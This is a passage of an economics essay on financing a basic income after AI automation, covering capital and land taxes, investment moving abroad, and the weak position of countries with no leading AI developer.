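A payment of $15,000 a year to every American would cost about $5 trillion, roughly a sixth of national output and nearly as much as the federal government collects in taxes. If the economy grew 30 per cent a year, after ten years the same payment would cost little more than 1 per cent of output. Redistribution is therefore hardest to afford early on, when many people may have lost their wages but the economy has not yet grown much.

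Taxes on wages can't finance a basic income if few people earn wages. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains to pay for one (Fortune, 2026). Trammell and Patel, like Piketty before them, look to a progressive tax on capital, which takes a higher percentage from larger fortunes. Such a tax would also narrow the gap between heavy and light savers. But a rate that seems high today might do little in an automated economy if returns on capital are much higher. An annual tax of 2 per cent of a person's wealth takes half of a 4 per cent return but only a fifteenth of a 30 per cent return.

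Taxing capital slows growth if the recipients spend money that owners would have reinvested. In a simple automated economy where all income comes from capital,

*growth = s × r × (1 − τ)*

where *s* is the fraction of after-tax income that owners reinvest, *r* is the return on capital and *τ* is the tax rate. With 80 per cent reinvested and a return of 30 per cent, the untaxed economy grows 24 per cent a year. A 25 per cent tax lowers growth to 18 per cent, and after ten years the economy is 39 per cent smaller than it would have been.

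People who depend on the payments might still want the high rate. A 5 per cent tax would allow growth of 22.8 per cent, but its payments would start at a fifth of the size of those under the high rate and take about 40 years to catch up. Few people without wages could wait that long. If the state put the revenue into a fund that reinvested 80 per cent of it, growth would return to 24 per cent, but people would have only the remaining fifth to spend. Giving people shares they can't sell would also leave them with too little to spend, since companies that reinvest all their profits pay no dividends.

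The tax could also drive investment abroad. High returns speed this up because most of the machines that will exist in a few years have yet to be built, as in Trammell and Patel's example of an investor with capital in two countries. If capital worldwide grew 30 per cent a year and investors only replaced worn-out machines in one high-tax country, that country's share of the world's capital would fall by almost three-quarters in five years, even if no one moved a data centre abroad.

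Governments could tax owners according to where they live rather than where their machines are, and tax them when they leave. They could also agree on a common rate. Such an agreement is possible, since more than 130 countries accepted a 15 per cent minimum tax on large multinationals in 2021. In January 2026, however, they agreed to exempt American-based groups, which include most of the leading AI companies, from much of it. A public fund that owns shares in a company receives dividends wherever the company moves, but it gets nothing from a new rival founded elsewhere.

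Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, and taxing land doesn't reduce the supply. But land and other natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income. Taxing away all of it would raise $625 a year per person at today's output, and would leave homeowners with land they couldn't sell and mining companies with no reason to look for new deposits. If resources kept their 5 per cent share through thousandfold growth, a tenth of their income would provide $62,500 a year per person. A land tax could therefore support everyone in a very rich world, but it would raise far too little at the start, and most of the revenue would go to countries with valuable land.

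### Countries with no AI company to tax

An American basic income would not help a Kenyan who lost her job to American AI. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the main protections against a permanent underclass work only within one country. American voters can elect a government that taxes AI companies, and the growing tax base is American too. The 193 countries without a leading AI developer have neither advantage.

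Other countries can tax what their residents buy from foreign AI companies, but they need some bargaining power to do so. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, because President Donald Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

Countries outside the United States may not be able to count on buying the AI at all. Leicht reports that Anthropic first released its model Claude Mythos in April 2026 to a limited group that included no firm or government outside the United States. Officials in Washington intervened when the company wanted to widen access. The Trump administration later used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off global access to another model, Claude Fable 5.

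Leicht expects countries on this periphery to do quite well by today's standards. They would keep growing, trade a little and receive some of the new medicines and machines late. But their share of the world economy would shrink, and they would have little say in what richer countries did to them. Leicht worries most about "middle powers" such as the larger European countries, which might shut out American AI to protect their own industries. Their firms would then have worse tools than foreign competitors and need still more protection, and reopening would become more painful each year. South Korea and Taiwan once protected their industries successfully, but they were then growing faster than the rest of the world.

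Leicht proposes that these countries offer land, electricity and money for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the AI that runs there. They could also build up industries the AI economy needs, such as chip-making machines in the Netherlands, memory chips in South Korea, and manufacturing in Germany and Japan. A country that hosts a data centre can cut its power, which gives the country something like Trammell and Ho's off switch. But that threat weakens as the chips age, unless the owner keeps sending new ones. Poor countries with unreliable electricity and few specialised industries have less to offer, and access to AI wouldn't by itself give their citizens an income.

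A country can own part of the AI companies abroad by buying foreign shares. Norway's fund already holds about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, and Trammell has urged poorer countries to start buying too. Their ownership would then depend on foreign courts and on governments that their citizens can't vote out. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Russia still legally owned the money but could not use it. Few countries will do anything comparable to that invasion, but a country that lived entirely on foreign shares would have to stay on good terms with the governments that could freeze them.
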